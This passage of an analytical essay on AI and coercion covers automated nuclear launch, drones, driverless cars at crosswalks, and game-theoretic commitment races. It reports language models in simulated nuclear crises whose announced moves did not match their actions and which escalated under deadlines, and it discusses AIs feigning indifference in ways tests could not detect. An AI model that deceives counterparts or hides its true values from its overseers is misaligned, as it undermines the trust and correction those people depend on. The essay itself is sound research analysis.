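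The study's design may also have affected the result. Each MP saw both versions, and someone who has just answered a question about a human threat may feel that a question about an automated one calls for a different answer. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that such effects are usually small. The study also had a small sample, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in credibility.

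Fear of accidents also matters, because backing down makes sense only to the extent that it lowers the chance of an attack. In Study 1, automation raised the estimated danger of crossing the line by 12.3 points, but it raised the estimated danger of an accidental launch when NATO did *not* cross the line by more than 13. On those averages, complying reduced the estimated danger no more when the machine controlled the launch than when Putin did. Schwartz and Horowitz remark that fear of an accident might encourage the target to give way, but it should do so only if the target expects Russia to switch the system off afterward. Otherwise, as Schelling's child noticed about an angry father, good behavior does not prevent the punishment.

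The scenario was in some ways a hard test for the theory, because Britain has its own nuclear weapons and a treaty obligation to Estonia, and Russia had made nuclear threats over Ukraine without carrying them out. In another way it was an easy test, because participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, concede that a real adversary would find this extremely difficult to verify. No state is likely to share the source code, and some might announce systems they have not built. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim to have such a system would be easier to believe from a government that is losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust his own officers. They also think a threat can work without full belief, as long as the adversary sees a reasonable chance that the system exists. They call the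 effects they found "meaningful but modest".

The experiments compared a human who could hold back with a machine that could not, so they did not test whether caring about casualties makes an AI's threats less credible. An AI that weighed the deaths on both sides and was free to decide would raise the same doubts about following through as a human leader who did so. A simple tripwire that launched whenever a sensor detected aircraft would remove those doubts without any AI in the ordinary sense. In these experiments, losing the option to stop is what adds credibility, and a government can give up that option without making its advisers or negotiators indifferent to war.

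### Weapons that make fighting cheap

A remote weapon such as a drone leaves the decision with a human but removes the danger to a pilot, so its owner loses little by carrying out the threat. In the earlier model, the weapon reduces c_A, the cost of war to A's population, without changing the weight A gives to that cost.

The agent that would lose 0.15 by bombing B's cities counts 0.1 for harm to its own people and 0.05 for half of the harm to B's. If drones could do the same damage without harming A's people, it would lose only 0.05, and its reservation share would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. Its concern for B's population would still restrain it. An agent that counted only harm to its own people would accept no less than 0.5, the same as an uncaring agent. Unlike an uncaring agent, it would not be neglecting its people, since the war would not harm them. Lower costs of war also narrow the bargaining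 range, so the two sides are more likely to go to war if they disagree about who would win.

*Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2018), by the political scientist Amy Zegart, argues that drones can make threats credible because an adversary can more easily believe in a punishment that costs the punisher little, especially if the punisher can keep it up for a long time and aim it precisely. Many theorists had assumed that drones would be poor tools of coercion, because a state that risks nobody's life shows no determination. Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that costly signals were less credible than theorists had assumed. Officers know more about military threats than the public does, but their survey answers may differ from what their governments would do under attack.

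The opposing argument comes from the theory of costly signaling. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguished between tying one's hands, which makes it costly to back down later, and sinking costs, which means taking on a cost up front that only a determined state would accept. Moving an army to the border sinks costs, and the adversary can treat it as evidence of determination because a bluffing state would not have done it. Sending drones requires little spending, so a bluffing state could do it too.

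These arguments concern different threats. For example, suppose B does not know how much A values a disputed district, and thinks any value from 0 to 0.2 is equally likely. A will accept a cost only if it values the district more than that. Raids by piloted aircraft would cost A 0.1, raids by drones 0.02, and a ground war 0.15.

| | Piloted raids | Drone raids |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A would carry out a threat to raid | 50% | 90% |
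| Chance that A would fight a ground war, once B has seen the raids | 50% | 28% |

Before any raids, B thinks there is a 25 percent chance that A would fight on the ground. Piloted raids raise that to 50 percent, because they rule out every value below 0.1. Drone raids rule out only the values below 0.02, so B learns almost nothing from them. If B cannot endure the drone raids, Zegart is right that it helps A to have a weapon it can use with little loss. If B can endure them and fears only a ground war, the signaling theorists are right that a state must risk something it values to coerce such an opponent.

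An AI agent that cares about its own side's casualties could threaten drone strikes as convincingly as an indifferent one. But if it sends only drones, an adversary may reasonably suspect that it is avoiding any action that risks its own soldiers. If it puts them at risk despite its known concern for them, it sends a stronger signal of resolve than an indifferent agent would by doing the same, because the indifferent agent is as willing to risk soldiers as drones.

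### Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launch

The United States, Britain, France and China have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) lists the main rules. Section 1638 of the American defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. In late 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to initiate a nuclear launch. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch.

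Singer doubts that these rules prevent anything leaders would otherwise do. Politicians, and autocrats especially, dislike giving up their most important decision, and he thinks Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would have considered the alternative. An AI trusted with launch would also have to withstand an enemy's attempts to manipulate its inputs, and there has been no nuclear war to provide training data. Perimeter supports part of his argument, since the Soviets, on Hoffman's account, rejected full automation. But the argument is weakest when leaders expect to be dead before they can decide. Soviet leaders were willing to give up the decision in that one case, and a leader who fears a surprise strike on the capital may feel the same today.

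For that reason the strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States needs a Dead Hand. They pointed to hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles, which leave less time to decide. A state that promises to keep a human in charge gives up this way of guaranteeing retaliation, but it has others. The airborne command post, which had people on board, gave Washington a similar guarantee, and Schwartz and Horowitz recommend strengthening the forces that would survive a first strike.

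The pledges also mean forgoing whatever automation would add to threats like the one in the experiments. A rough calculation using the earlier rule for binding oneself suggests that this is worth little to a leader who counts the harm. Suppose automation lowers the chance that NATO intervenes from 47 to 42 percent, matching the difference in public support in Study 1. Suppose also that if NATO did intervene, the machine would launch but the leader would hold back. Automation then reduces the expected harm only if the leader considers the nuclear launch and all that follows less than about an eighth as bad as NATO's intervention. With a fall of nine points, as among the MPs, the threshold rises to about a quarter. Neither is plausible for a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed alliance, even before allowing for false alarms, so only a leader who gave little weight to the consequences would want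 the machine.

In return, the pledges keep a human in Petrov's position who can disbelieve a warning. That protection works only if the person has the time and confidence to overrule the computer. Automation bias could turn human approval into a formality, and none of the rules Singer lists would prevent this. A hacker who can feed false data to a warning system could also deceive a human who depends on it.

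Schwartz and Horowitz favor a binding treaty among more of the nuclear powers, which each signatory would also write into its own law. They admit that verifying compliance might be impossible but think a formal promise would make the consequences of breaking it worse. The present pledges cover only nuclear weapons, so governments remain free to automate conventional strikes and to let an AI decide what to demand before anyone considers a launch.

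## What happens to restrained machines under pressure

Driverless cars are the most familiar machines built to avoid doing harm. Their makers design them never to hit a pedestrian, and pedestrians know it. A street crossing is therefore an everyday, small-scale contest with a machine that won't carry out a threat.

### Chicken at the crosswalk

In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, they crash. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to analyze who gives way when a pedestrian wants to cross in front of a driverless car. He concluded that pedestrians will be able to act with impunity because the cars will avoid risk, whereas a human driver might be drunk or distracted and fail to stop. According to Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a good way to win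 at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who would rather die than lose, which a driverless car can't do.

Even slight doubt that a car will stop is enough to make a pedestrian wait. Suppose waiting takes 3 seconds, and he would give up 3 million seconds, about five weeks, to avoid being hit. His critical risk is then one in a million, so he should wait if the car is any more likely than that to keep going. A car that always stops never exceeds that limit, but human drivers are probably inattentive often enough to do so.

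A car that gave the pedestrian's safety as much weight as he does, and its passenger's time as much weight as the passenger does, would also accept a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the pedestrian to save 3 seconds. A rule of always stopping is stricter because it gives the pedestrian's safety unlimited weight against delay.

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models the encounter between a car and a pedestrian as a series of turns. On each turn, both choose to move one or two squares toward the point where their paths cross. As they get closer, each becomes more likely to slow down, but there is always some chance that neither will. Because of this small chance of a collision, the pedestrian doesn't step out every time.

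Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the model with a real vehicle and 27 volunteers, who each made 20 crossings. For safety, the researchers limited the vehicle to 0.2 meters per second and slowed the volunteers by making them place one foot on every floor tile. When the pedestrian and vehicle were on course to meet, the pedestrian went first 57 percent of the time. The volunteers behaved as if meeting the vehicle would be no worse than a 3-second delay, though anyone would consider a real collision much worse. Soni and Fox suggest that the volunteers were partly avoiding the discomfort of having the vehicle come too close, and may also have trusted the person on board to stop it.

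The operator made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved all said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. So a few people did exploit a guaranteed stop. But Soni and Fox did not compare their vehicle with one that always yielded, so we can't tell from the experiment how much such a vehicle would lose.

### What happened on the streets

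Real driverless cars have never been quite as deferential as the theory assumes. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes a test in which the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo taxis failing to stop for him in one week at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco.

In other situations Waymos were very passive. For example, when they reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, they waited for it to go. The company has since made them more assertive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, said this was "really necessary" for expanding the service in San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it. William Riggs, an engineering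 professor, saw another creep forward before someone had finished crossing (WDEF, *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*). Ludwick was talking about busy streets in general, so the change is only weak evidence that people were taking advantage of the cars.

Waymo still does not let its cars drive at someone standing close to them. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), which draws on reporting by the *New York Times*, describes an attack on Doug Fulop and two other passengers in January 2026. A man punched the windows of their Waymo and shouted at them for six minutes. The car did not move, and the company's support staff had no way to override it. The car drove off once the man stepped far enough away.

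Another passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, was in a Waymo in Los Angeles when five people on e-bikes surrounded it and demanded that he open the doors. He said he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked and tried to make him hand over his wallet. The attackers could stop the car from moving but could not get anything from it by intimidation.

The caution also has safety drawbacks and benefits. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. When the Waymos made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious, and in six crashes another vehicle rear-ended a yielding Waymo. But Waymo estimates that its cars have had 92 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. That estimate includes some of the more assertive driving because it runs through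 the end of 2025, but it could hide a small increase in risk.

It is unclear how many pedestrians exploit the cars. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* predicts that the habit will spread as pedestrians, cyclists and delivery drivers discover they can get away with it. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) found signs in near-miss data that pedestrians are more cautious around automated vehicles, perhaps because they don't know how the vehicles will behave. If so, the caution may fade as people get used to the vehicles.

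Passengers may respond by choosing a less restrained driver. In one scenario described in Scientific American, people keep driving themselves because a driverless car would be too slow on streets full of pedestrians who are confident it will stop. Their choice would be similar to a country's choice of a biased leader, except that they would only be trying to save time.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

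A language model's restraint is harder to specify than a car's rule about stopping, because it comes largely from training. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash behaved as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced its own intended move and then chose an action. The announcement, or signal, did not have to match the action, and neither model could see the other's choice before making its own. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a score that the models could not see. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration scored 125, a limited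 nuclear strike 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and gained more if the gap was larger. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory at the deadline won. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

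| Model | Open-ended games | Games with deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with deadlines. In the open-ended games, it usually said it would show restraint and then did. Payne concludes that its opponents believed it and so learned that they could safely escalate. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but once it moved to more serious options, it usually did more than it had announced.

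In one deadline game, a contest for mineral deposits, the side with more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a limited strike and won. In two other games, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as bluffs shortly before GPT-5.2 defeated it.

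Payne suspects the restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Raters may prefer peaceful answers, so the model may learn to avoid escalation even when a game rewards escalating. He thinks this training creates a high threshold for escalation, which a deadline can push the model across. He could not check this because OpenAI has not disclosed enough about how it trained the model.

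But GPT-5.2 could have behaved this way without any change in how much it cared about the costs of war. In an open-ended game, a player that gives ground can hope to win it back. On the last turn of a winner-take-all game, giving ground means losing everything, which raises the player's critical risk. So even an agent whose concern for casualties stayed constant would take bigger risks as the deadline approached.

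### When restraint meets restraint

Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the full 40 turns, and neither went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. One slowly lost territory but finished only 0.48 points behind. Two copies of Claude finished in 7 turns. One was 3.95 points behind on turn 5, close to defeat, but on turn 7 it threatened to destroy the other's cities and won.

Restraint therefore hurt GPT-5.2 much less against itself than against Claude, as one would expect from the game of Hawk and Dove. But the two models played themselves in different scenarios. The copies of GPT-5.2 were in a dispute that tested a country's loyalty to its allies, while the copies of Claude were a rising power and a declining one, and the rising power was told in its prompt that this was its moment to challenge the established order. One game per pair is not enough to separate the effect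 of the model from that of the scenario.

Nuclear moves seldom made an opponent back down. Payne counted 268 actions at the nuclear level, including mere announcements, where he could see the response. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of them, and after 18 percent of those that scored 450 or more. To tell whether the nuclear moves had any deterrent effect, we would need to know how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves. De-escalating also tended to lose territory under the rules of the game.

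### Did opponents exploit GPT-5.2's restraint?

Those rules make it hard to tell whether GPT-5.2 lost because its opponents knew it was restrained. A player that chooses a conventional attack while its opponent deploys nuclear weapons loses ground even if the opponent had expected a much more aggressive move. In the bargaining model, by contrast, an adversary has to know or guess that an agent cares about the costs of war before it can exploit that.

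The scoring also left out the main reason for restraint, which is to avoid killing people. Nuclear strikes destroyed military forces, but the number of people killed did not affect who won, so a model that tried to avoid killing people gave up territory without gaining anything in the score. The two sides also could not agree to divide the territory and stop. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing.

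Two of Payne's measurements fit poorly with the idea that GPT-5.2 lost because opponents found its restraint especially believable. He asked the models to rate how reliably their opponents followed through on their stated aims. Across all games, GPT-5.2 received the top rating most often, 51 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for Claude. But in the open-ended games, which it lost, it did so only 43 percent of the time, slightly less often than Claude. Its figure rose to 67 percent in the games with deadlines, when it was using nuclear weapons.

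The other measurement concerns conditional threats, in which a player states what it will do if its opponent takes a certain step. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these and Claude made 34. Opponents de-escalated after 27 percent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 percent of Claude's. The gap should have been larger if opponents had learned to ignore GPT-5.2. But these figures combine both kinds of game, so there could still be a difference in the open-ended ones. Claude's private reasoning better supports Payne's interpretation. In one open-ended game, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 was undermining its own threats by repeatedly de-escalating.

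The number of games is also small. GPT-5.2 won six and lost six of its games against other models. If those wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, the chance of it losing all four open-ended ones would have been about 3 percent. That is suggestive, but Payne could have made many other comparisons with the same data.

The deadlines also came with different scenarios. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive and the other would face annihilation. In another, defeat would mean the end of the nation's independence, and the models were told that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario. He mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 still held back. This suggests that the deadline mattered, but those rounds were not among the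 21 games.

Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would make it more extreme. GPT-5.2 launched an all-out nuclear war in two games, both times because of such an accident. It had chosen a final warning in one game and several smaller nuclear strikes in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

Before the second of these accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its strikes would avoid population centers and hit only military targets. This is the closest the tournament comes to evidence of concern for casualties. But a model could write the same thing to avoid retaliation or out of a habit learned in training. Payne did not vary the number of people who would die, so he could not test whether GPT-5.2 held back more when more lives were at stake. All three companies have since released newer models, which may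 behave differently.

Payne also summarizes a 2025 tournament he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which language models repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did very badly among hostile players. This is clearer evidence of exploitation, because a player in this game profits directly by betraying an opponent it expects to cooperate. However, the models differ in many ways, so the tournament doesn't isolate the effect of caring about the other player.

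### Asking models one question at a time

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested models without an opponent so that they could collect many more observations. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and asked eight models to recommend a course of action. They expanded these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model was advising and adding sentences about the danger. Each model answered each prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

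Half of the scenarios were about escalation. The model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. The share of responses that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended a nuclear attack in less than 2 percent of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

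GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and reacted far less to pressure in the benchmark than in Payne's tournament. In the benchmark, it chose the nuclear options 4.2 percentage points more often when added sentences described the country's survival as at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. In the tournament, it used nuclear weapons in about one in six open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The two measures are not directly comparable, since a game gives a model many chances to escalate and a benchmark question gives it only one. Still, alarming language alone is unlikely to explain the whole change in Payne's games, and losing ground to an opponent as time runs out may matter more.

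Which country a model advised had a larger effect. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. A designer who wanted an AI to give deaths a fixed weight would have to check that the weight stayed the same whichever country the AI served.

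Models that showed restraint in one kind of decision did not always show it in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58 percent of responses, more than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. When asked whether to join an arms-control agreement, it declined 69 percent of the time. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it turned down arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

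The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adversary with a copy of such a model could run it many times, but would learn only how likely it was to choose each option. If the model launched a nuclear strike in one run out of five, it would pose a 20 percent risk, enough to deter anyone whose critical risk was lower. This would be a threat that leaves something to chance, although the model's owner had not chosen to make it.

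Jensen and colleagues measured how willing models are to recommend force. Each question in the benchmark stands alone, so no adversary can learn that a model is restrained and demand more from it. Testing how an adversary would use that knowledge requires a different experiment.

### An experiment that would isolate concern for costs

Such an experiment should start with a single model and make versions of it that differ only in how much weight they give to the costs of war, which researchers could do with instructions or further training. To check that this worked, they would need to ask each version many times to choose between a war and various guaranteed shares of the disputed good. The share at which a version switches between war and accepting the share is its reservation share. If its answers vary a lot from run to run, the version doesn't have a stable weight to study.

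Two versions of the agent from the earlier bargaining model would be enough to begin with. The uncaring agent accepts no less than 0.5, while the caring agent gives weight to both sides and accepts 0.2. The adversary makes one final offer, and if the agent refuses, they fight the same evenly matched war as in the earlier model.

The researchers would also vary what they tell the adversary about the agent, independently of what the agent is really like. The theory makes a different prediction for each combination:

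| Real agent | What the adversary believes | Offer | Result | Agent's population gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncaring | Uncaring | 0.5 | Settlement | 0.5 |
| Uncaring | Caring | 0.2 | War | 0.4 on average |
| Caring | Uncaring | 0.5 | Settlement | 0.5 |
| Caring | Caring | 0.2 | Settlement | 0.2 |

If the caring agent gets 0.5 when the adversary thinks it is uncaring and 0.2 when the adversary knows the truth, the adversary's knowledge causes the loss. If the agent gets the same offer in both cases, the adversary is not exploiting the agent. A third version of the agent, which counts only its own population's costs and accepts 0.4, would show how much of the loss comes from caring about the other side.

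Researchers who don't want to lie to human adversaries could use equal numbers of caring and uncaring agents and truthfully say that each agent's label has an 80 percent chance of being right. An adversary should then think there is an 80 percent chance that an agent labeled "caring" is caring, and a 20 percent chance that one labeled "uncaring" is. In the earlier example, a harsh offer was worthwhile if the chance that the agent was caring was above 25 percent, so the predicted offers stay the same.

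A second set of games could test threats. The agent would announce that it will retaliate if the adversary seizes something, and the researchers would record whether the adversary seizes it anyway and whether the agent follows through. They should vary how many people would die if the agent retaliated, because an agent that cares about casualties should become less willing to retaliate as that number rises, while one that only avoids violent language might not.

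To test the effect of deadlines separately, the researchers should run each scenario with and without one, keeping the losses from giving way the same. An agent that becomes more aggressive only when it would lose more by giving way may be weighing the consequences consistently. If it becomes more aggressive just because time is short, its concern for the costs of war is less stable than its designers might think. The researchers should also leave out random accidents or use the same ones in every condition.

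The procedures that Jensen and colleagues recommend would help, especially repeating each prompt, shuffling the order of the options and changing which country the model represents. The experiment would also need far more than 21 games, with about 400 in each condition, to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the rate of war from 50 to 60 percent.

The choice of adversary also matters. In the earlier tests of AI negotiators, agents often worked out what their partners wanted but gained little from it. If such an agent failed to exploit a caring opponent, the reason might just be that it bargains poorly. The researchers should therefore include as adversaries both a simple program that always makes the most profitable offer given what it has been told and human players, who might exploit an AI's concern more readily than a person's.

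## When every side tries to care less first

In the experiment just described, researchers would set each agent's values. In a real rivalry, each government chooses its own agent's values and knows that the other is choosing too. In Jackson and Morelli's model, a country gains by installing a biased leader only if the other side has not done the same, and two leaders with a bias of 3 end up at war. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a more general version of this trap for AI systems, called a commitment race, in which each side tries to commit itself before it learns what the other has committed to.

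### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo's argument is about consequentialists, his term for agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent does not care how its options came about, even if an adversary made them bad on purpose. He calls these agents bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to a credible threat whenever refusing would be worse. If two of them play chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins, because the other will then swerve.

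The earlier bargaining model shows how strong the temptation is. Suppose A and B each count their own population's costs and expect 0.4 from war. If both stay free to compromise, they split the good evenly. Either can bind itself beforehand to demand 0.55 and to fight if it gets less.

| | B stays free | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| A stays free | 0.5 each | A gets 0.45, B gets 0.55 |
| A binds itself | A gets 0.55, B gets 0.45 | War, worth 0.4 to each |

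A gains 0.05 by binding itself if B is free, and loses 0.05 if B is already bound. If A does not know whether B is bound, it should bind itself whenever it thinks B is less than 50% likely to be bound. If each side thinks this about the other, both bind themselves and they go to war.

A larger demand makes things worse. If each side could bind itself to demand 0.6, the side that gave way would get 0.4, which is no better than war. Neither side would then lose anything by binding itself, whatever the other had done.

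### What "first" means

Kokotajlo points out that going first in such a race has little to do with clock time. Each agent learns about the others while making its own choices, and a consequentialist gives way to any commitments it knows of when it chooses. Suppose A secretly retrains its AI in January to refuse anything below 0.55, and B secretly does the same in June. A gains nothing from its five-month lead, because B did not know about A's AI when it retrained its own.

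An agent can also lose to a commitment that its opponent hasn't made yet. Suppose A studies a copy of B's system in January and works out that B will bind itself in June whatever A does. If A is a consequentialist, it will plan to give way. B then gets the advantage of moving first, even though it doesn't bind itself until June.

Thinking about an adversary can therefore be a disadvantage, because an agent that works out what its adversary will do adjusts to it, and an adversary that bound itself before thinking won't adjust in return. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger part of a growing pot. Both would gain if they kept passing, but each wants to take the money just before the other does. Similarly, all the agents would gain by learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing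 early, when it knows less.

In some of the cases that worry Kokotajlo, the agents can observe each other's thoughts, which makes bluffing impossible. An adversary with a copy of a military AI would come close to observing its thoughts. AI could also make it much easier to make binding commitments. Kokotajlo mentions Inigo Montoya, the swordsman in *The Princess Bride*, who devotes his life to revenge only after someone murders his father. An AI might get the same resolve from a change to its code. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. He asks us to imagine how badly that would have gone if she could have made any threat credible.

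### Two AIs with different ideas of fairness

An AI can end up in such a war without wanting more than its share. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Many years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

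The two standards agree in many simple cases, including an even contest over one territory, but not all. Suppose A and B must divide 90 units of water and will both get nothing if they fight. A can use all 90 units, while B can use at most 45. The Nash solution gives each of them 45. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 60 and B 30, so that each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If A follows the second standard and B the first, A claims 60 and B claims 45, which is 15 units more than there are. Each sees the other as a bully and punishes it, although both would have done far better with either division than by fighting.

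Both AIs might also care a great deal about the people a war would kill, but once they have bound themselves to punish, that concern can no longer affect what they do. Kokotajlo does not think such disasters are the default outcome and is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing them.

### Three ways to stop caring

If an AI's builder removes its concern for war's victims, an adversary that learns of the change in time will expect the AI to refuse harsh terms. This gives the builder a reason to make the change early, before the adversary settles on its own values and before anyone knows what future disputes will be about. But an AI might also refuse harsh terms because it ignores threats as a matter of policy while still caring about the victims, or because it is only pretending not to care.

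The caring agent from the earlier examples accepts 0.2. Each version tries to convince B that it will fight if offered less than 0.5. The table shows what A's population can expect when B makes the final offer.

| Version | B believes it and offers 0.5 | B offers 0.2 anyway | Weight on deaths in other decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed values | 0.5 | War, 0.4 on average | None |
| Policy of refusing | 0.5 | War, 0.4 on average | Full |
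| Feigned indifference | 0.5 | Accepts 0.2 | Full, except where it would spoil the act |

Changing the agent's values has the same results in this game as giving it a policy of refusal, but the results differ once a war has begun. Suppose B offers a ceasefire that would save thousands of lives but leave A with slightly less territory than it could expect from fighting on. An agent with changed values would turn it down. It would also choose a faster advance over one that left time to evacuate a town, even a town of its own citizens. The change that makes the agent bargain harder also endangers its own population in every decision where their lives conflict with something the agent still wants.

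The damage may also be hard to undo. An agent that no longer cares about the dead has no reason of its own to want that concern back, so its government would have to notice the problem and correct it. Under MacIntosh's proposal, the agent's preferences would change only after an attack. This would avoid much of the damage, but the agent would still care too little in the war that followed.

An agent with a policy of ignoring threats can accept the ceasefire and evacuate the town. Its builder can also decide how low an offer must be for the agent to refuse it. A's population prefers 0.45 to war, so the builder could let the agent accept 0.45, although B would offer no more if it knew this. If B does not know about the policy or has already committed itself, the agent will fight a war that it should avoid by its own values. The agent also has to distinguish threats from reasonable demands,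 which the two AIs with different standards of fairness failed to do.

An adversary may find a policy of refusing harsh offers harder to believe than a real change of values, because a caring agent has a reason to drop the policy when such an offer arrives. The policy also doesn't make the agent's own threats credible. For that, the agent would need a further policy of carrying them out, and its values would then have little influence on its decisions when the most lives were at stake.

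Feigned indifference does the least harm of the three while it lasts. The act does not have to be perfect, because in the earlier example B makes the mild offer as long as it thinks the chance that A is caring is below 25 percent. If B sees through the act, A's population gets 0.2, the same as if the agent had never pretended. But B will watch how the agent behaves elsewhere. To stay convincing, the agent might have to pass up a ceasefire or leave people in danger when it could have helped them, and the act would then lead to some of the deaths the agent was supposed to prevent. A's own government also could not tell from tests whether an AI that has learned to answer every question as though deaths did not matter was pretending or meant it.

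The harm can go beyond a bad settlement. If an AI that shares our values got into fights with many other agents, Kokotajlo writes, "We'd wish we built a paperclip maximizer instead." A paperclip maximizer is a standard example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips and is indifferent to people. He does not explain the remark, but one reason is that an adversary would threaten paperclips to put pressure on a paperclip maximizer, whereas it would hurt people to get at an AI that cares about them.

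That does not make indifference a good design. A paperclip maximizer would not protect anyone either, and it might use up what people need to live. Kokotajlo's comparison favors the maximizer only if being a target in such fights is worse than being neglected. That could be true if adversaries carried out extreme threats, but not if they rarely did. Some proposals try to keep the AI's concern for people while making them less of a target, for example by giving the AI a harmless surrogate goal for adversaries to threaten instead.

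### Can a caring AI copy a ruthless one?

The case for caring less assumes that concern for people is a handicap in competition. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers a reason to doubt this, based on an argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what humans want, controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. Humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group gained influence as effectively as the AI did, they should all end up with equal influence, so humans would keep 99 percent of the total.

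Taylor's argument requires what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. For any strategy that the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size must have a matching strategy that gains them about as much influence, and they must be able to decide later how to use it. Stealing a strategy here means copying it. If the AI makes a profitable investment, an aligned AI can make the same kind of investment and put the money in a different account. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, compares a utilitarian with a paperclip maximizer. They would fight, trade and gather resources in the same way, and differ only in what they did with the resources.

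If the assumption always held, nobody would need to build an AI that cared less. But Christiano lists eleven ways it could fail, and several come from caring about people. An aligned AI has to keep humans alive because they want to live and because it needs them to tell it what they want. A rival that does not need humans can threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems humans depend on. Christiano notes that machines also depend on complicated infrastructure, so the aligned AI could have the advantage instead.

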